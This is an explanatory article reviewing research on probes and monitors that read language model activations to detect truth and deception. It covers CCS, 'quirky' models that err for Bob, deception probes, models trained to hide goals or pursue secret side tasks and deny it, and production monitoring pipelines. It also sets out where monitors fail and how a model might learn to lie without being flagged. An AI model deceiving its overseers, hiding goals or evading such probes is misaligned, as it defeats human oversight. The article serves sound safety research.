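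Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. So CCS could still find the right answers in the activations when the model's output had become less reliable. However, the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", and the researchers counted whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

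### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

The argument for CCS assumes that few features other than truth behave consistently when a statement is negated. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of a question can behave this way. Let h be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. For a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though it tracks only whether the number of letters is even.

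The proof shows that such probes can exist but doesn't show that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They tested whether probes of a language model called Chinchilla could tell if film reviews were positive. When they added "Banana" to half the prompts at random and "Shed" to the rest, CCS did no better than chance at this task. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting point, instead identified the added word with 100 per cent accuracy.

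A more realistic version added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matched the one at the end of the prompt.

In another experiment, the prompt gave examples in which Alice classified texts correctly, except for texts about companies, which she got wrong on purpose because she disliked capitalism. The prompt never stated her opinion on the text being tested. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. Two other methods that use no labels mostly gave the right answer.

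A language model has to represent many people's beliefs to predict what they write, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. More consistency tests may therefore not single out the model's own knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same difficulty. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, the final "Yes" or "No", but the next most prominent difference need not be truth. Probes trained with labels did well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, but they require correct labels, which unsupervised probes do not.

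### Models trained to err for Bob

One way around this is to train the probe on labeled easy questions and hope that it still works on hard ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 96 models trained to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". In the addition task, for instance, the model judged whether a sum was right, and for Bob it accepted a sum only if the first digit was one too high.

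The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name. On these prompts, the right answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either. Prompts with Bob's name separate the two, much as a theft behind a perfect screen separates the direct translator from the human simulator. Probes on the middle layers usually still predicted the right answer while the model gave Bob's wrong one. Probes on later layers behaved less predictably.

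Mallen and colleagues measured success by the share of a performance gap that a probe closes:

(AUC − AUC_floor)/(AUC_ceiling − AUC_floor)

AUC measures how reliably the probe ranks true examples above false ones. The floor is the AUC of a probe that learned Bob's wrong labels, and the ceiling is the AUC of one that learned the right labels on Alice's prompts. The best method closed 89 per cent of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained it on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. It closed 75 per cent of the gap, with an AUC of about 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. CCS closed 15 per cent when the researchers trained it on all the questions without labels.

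Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector that needs no examples of errors. It learns the usual pattern of probe scores across the layers from Alice's easy questions and flags anything far from that pattern. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. Some of this performance may come from the name in the prompt, since a detector that responded only to "Bob" would do just as well.

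The knowledge in these models was unusually convenient to probe. Their training required them to keep giving Alice right answers, so the information had to stay available, and the training did not reward hiding it from a probe.

### From falsehood to deception

A false answer can be an honest mistake, so a probe that detects falsehood does not necessarily detect deception. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research addressed this in 2025 with a probe trained on instructions to deceive. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes and reproduces the method. Each training example is an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by a simple factual statement with its last five words removed. The probe learns from the activations at the last five remaining tokens. Most of the difference between the honest and deceptive examples therefore comes from the instruction.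 To score an answer, the method averages the probe's scores over the answer's tokens. It flags answers that score above a threshold, which is set so that 1 per cent of ordinary chatbot answers exceed it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers in role-playing scenarios, with false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole answers. When they corrected the threshold, the probe caught 73.2 per cent.

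Later tests raised doubts about what this probe responds to. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes trained on pairs of instructions often flag harmless fiction and role play as deceptive. They may be responding to the difference between factual and creative writing. If so, they would fail the first test of tracking, because their output changes with the style of the text even when its honesty stays the same.

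### Lies on instruction and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared several detectors on two kinds of lie. They told 31 models to lie in answer to trivia questions that each model answered correctly when not told to lie. They also trained 13 models to hide something. One of these treats every user as a woman. It uses feminine endings when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

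A model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still represents the sky as blue. It may instead have changed its belief or learned to repeat the sentence automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that earlier studies had used and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. In their own models, they kept only cases where the model stated the hidden belief in its written reasoning and contradicted it in its answer.

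Each detector's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it flagged and the share of honest answers it did not flag. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Pattern of answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

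Some of the drop comes from the threshold. Both probes had an AUC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so they still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but the threshold that suited ordinary conversations no longer separated the two. The probes also failed for different reasons. When the researchers gave an untrained model the gender secret as an instruction, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.50 and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. So the first probe misses this kind of lie whether the model is trained or instructed to tell it, while the training seems to make the second less accurate.

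An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours the judge because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

Benchmarks can also be wrong about which answers are lies. In one part of Liars' Bench (Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), a model counts as lying if it answers a question correctly in a harmless setting and incorrectly in a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answers marked as correct, and found disagreements for 34 per cent of the supposed lies and 13 per cent of the honest answers. Even a perfect detector would score poorly on such data. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that detectors often fail when moved from one type of lie to another, particularly if the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

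### A larger and better-balanced training set

In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues released 163,016 transcripts for training probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes but believes are false. In nearly all the transcripts, either the text or common knowledge establishes what the model should believe. For example, a tool may return one result while the model tells the user another.

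Many transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the researchers vary both the original answer and the reply.

| Original answer | Reply | Is the reply true? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Yes |
| Honest | No | No |
| Deceptive | Yes | No |
| Deceptive | No | Yes |

If the four combinations are equally common, a probe that follows only the word "Yes" or only the dishonest tone of the original answer is right half the time. To do better, it has to combine the two. The researchers also balanced transcript length and included both text that the models had written and text from elsewhere in the same settings, so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut.

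To use a probe, they usually put both replies after the same conversation and subtract one score from the other:

contrast = score("Yes") − score("No")

If a sinister topic adds 2 points to each score, the contrast stays the same.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and a secret instruction to also do something else. After each step, the probe scored the agent's reply to a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" Steps before the agent started the secret task counted as honest, even though the secret instruction was already in its prompt. A probe that detected only the instruction would therefore have raised false alarms on those steps.

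The best probes had an AUC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a set of such tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best AI monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena, another set, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These differences are small, but they were larger at a low false-alarm rate. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of honest steps, the best probe for one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the text monitor. The researchers set that threshold using the test data, which a company could not do in advance. BashArena's long tasks also produced false alarms until the researchers asked specifically about "a hidden side task".

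The better results don't depend much on more complicated probes. The researchers compared groups of linear probes with a small neural network that reads several layers and many tokens. On most of the larger models, all the designs had AUCs within 0.05 of one another, but on Kimi K3 the more complicated probes scored 0.98 and the linear ones 0.89. Performance was still improving with more training data when the researchers had used all they had.

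### The same denial, true and false

Hollinsworth and colleagues applied the second test of tracking to two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to pursue it, so the same denial was a lie from that model and true from the other. A monitor that reads only the text cannot tell the two apart. The probe, which reads the activations, separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995. It flagged 94 per cent of the lies and 3 per cent of the honest denials.

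The two models had different training, so their activations could also differ for reasons unrelated to lying. The researchers therefore compared each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. They used eight models, seven from Cooney and colleagues. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 for one trained to do badly at maths. This comparison keeps the model the same but changes the topic, so a probe might be detecting a topic that appeared often in the model's training instead of deception.

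The eighth model provides some evidence against that explanation. The researchers trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with users on the free tier. The probe flagged 94 per cent of its denials to business customers, which were lies, but only 2 per cent of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the "persona" the model adopts with free users may not believe that it has the goal. If they are right, a probe could flag nothing in an audit and still be correct about what the model believed at the time.

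A much simpler method did about as well as the probe on the eight models. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This method had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The models evidently had not learned to keep a lie from affecting their output probabilities, so the test cannot show whether a probe would catch a model that had.

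### Controls for topic, tone and mistakes

A high score is evidence of deception only if the test rules out the things that usually accompany it.

| What the probe might follow | How to check |
|---|---|
| Topic | Compare honest and dishonest answers to the same question |
| Tone | Compare opposite replies to the same conversation |
| An instruction to lie | Include steps where the model hasn't yet acted on it, or lies without any instruction |
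| Fiction and role play | Include harmless stories among the honest examples |
| Falsehood by mistake | Use questions that the model answers correctly without pressure |

Hollinsworth and colleagues combined the checks for topic and mistakes in one experiment. They kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then added a hint pointing to another answer. The model followed the hint only some of the time, which gave both honest and dishonest answers to the same question. The probe separated the two almost perfectly for all but the smallest models, and for most of them the model's own probabilities of "Yes" and "No" worked nearly as well.

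Another of their experiments has weaker controls. Chinese models often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions, and the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The researchers labeled the answers using another AI model's ratings of how deceptive each one was, and kept only the highest- and lowest-rated answers. Answers that closely follow the official line probably also differ in tone from truthful ones, so the AUC may partly reflect tone.

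Role play is the hardest case to label. A model playing a character may represent the character's false beliefs as its own during the story, in which case it is not lying by the usual definition. Probes for knowing falsehoods also leave out an important kind of deception, which is misleading someone by saying only true things. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not train their probes to detect it.

### Turning activations into text

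A probe tests for one property that someone chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended tool from Anthropic. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other is trained to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

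When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this tool produced descriptions suggesting that the model believed it was being tested, although the model had not written this anywhere. Nobody had to train a probe for that belief. The researchers had to check their findings with other methods because the tool's training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being accurate or even readable. A false description could earn the same reward as a true one if the second copy could rebuild the activations from it equally well. CCS has a similar weakness, since answers other than the truth can also achieve a low loss.

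### Monitors in use

Companies already use activations to monitor their models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and a human response. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built similar systems against misuse by users. These start with a probe that uses little compute and pass suspicious cases to a language model.

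The later stages are necessary because most of a probe's alarms can be false when deception is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million answers are deceptive, and that a probe catches 73 per cent of them and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the honest ones. It raises 73 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 140 is real. Checking those 10,072 answers a second time still takes much less work than carefully reviewing all million.

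Demand for such monitors is growing because a model's written reasoning may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text now support monitors Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

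Cooney and colleagues note that they did not test how well a detector works on a model trained to evade it. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning is a reason to worry about such training. If a developer rewards a model for a low deception score, the model could learn to be honest, or to lie with activations that the probe doesn't flag.
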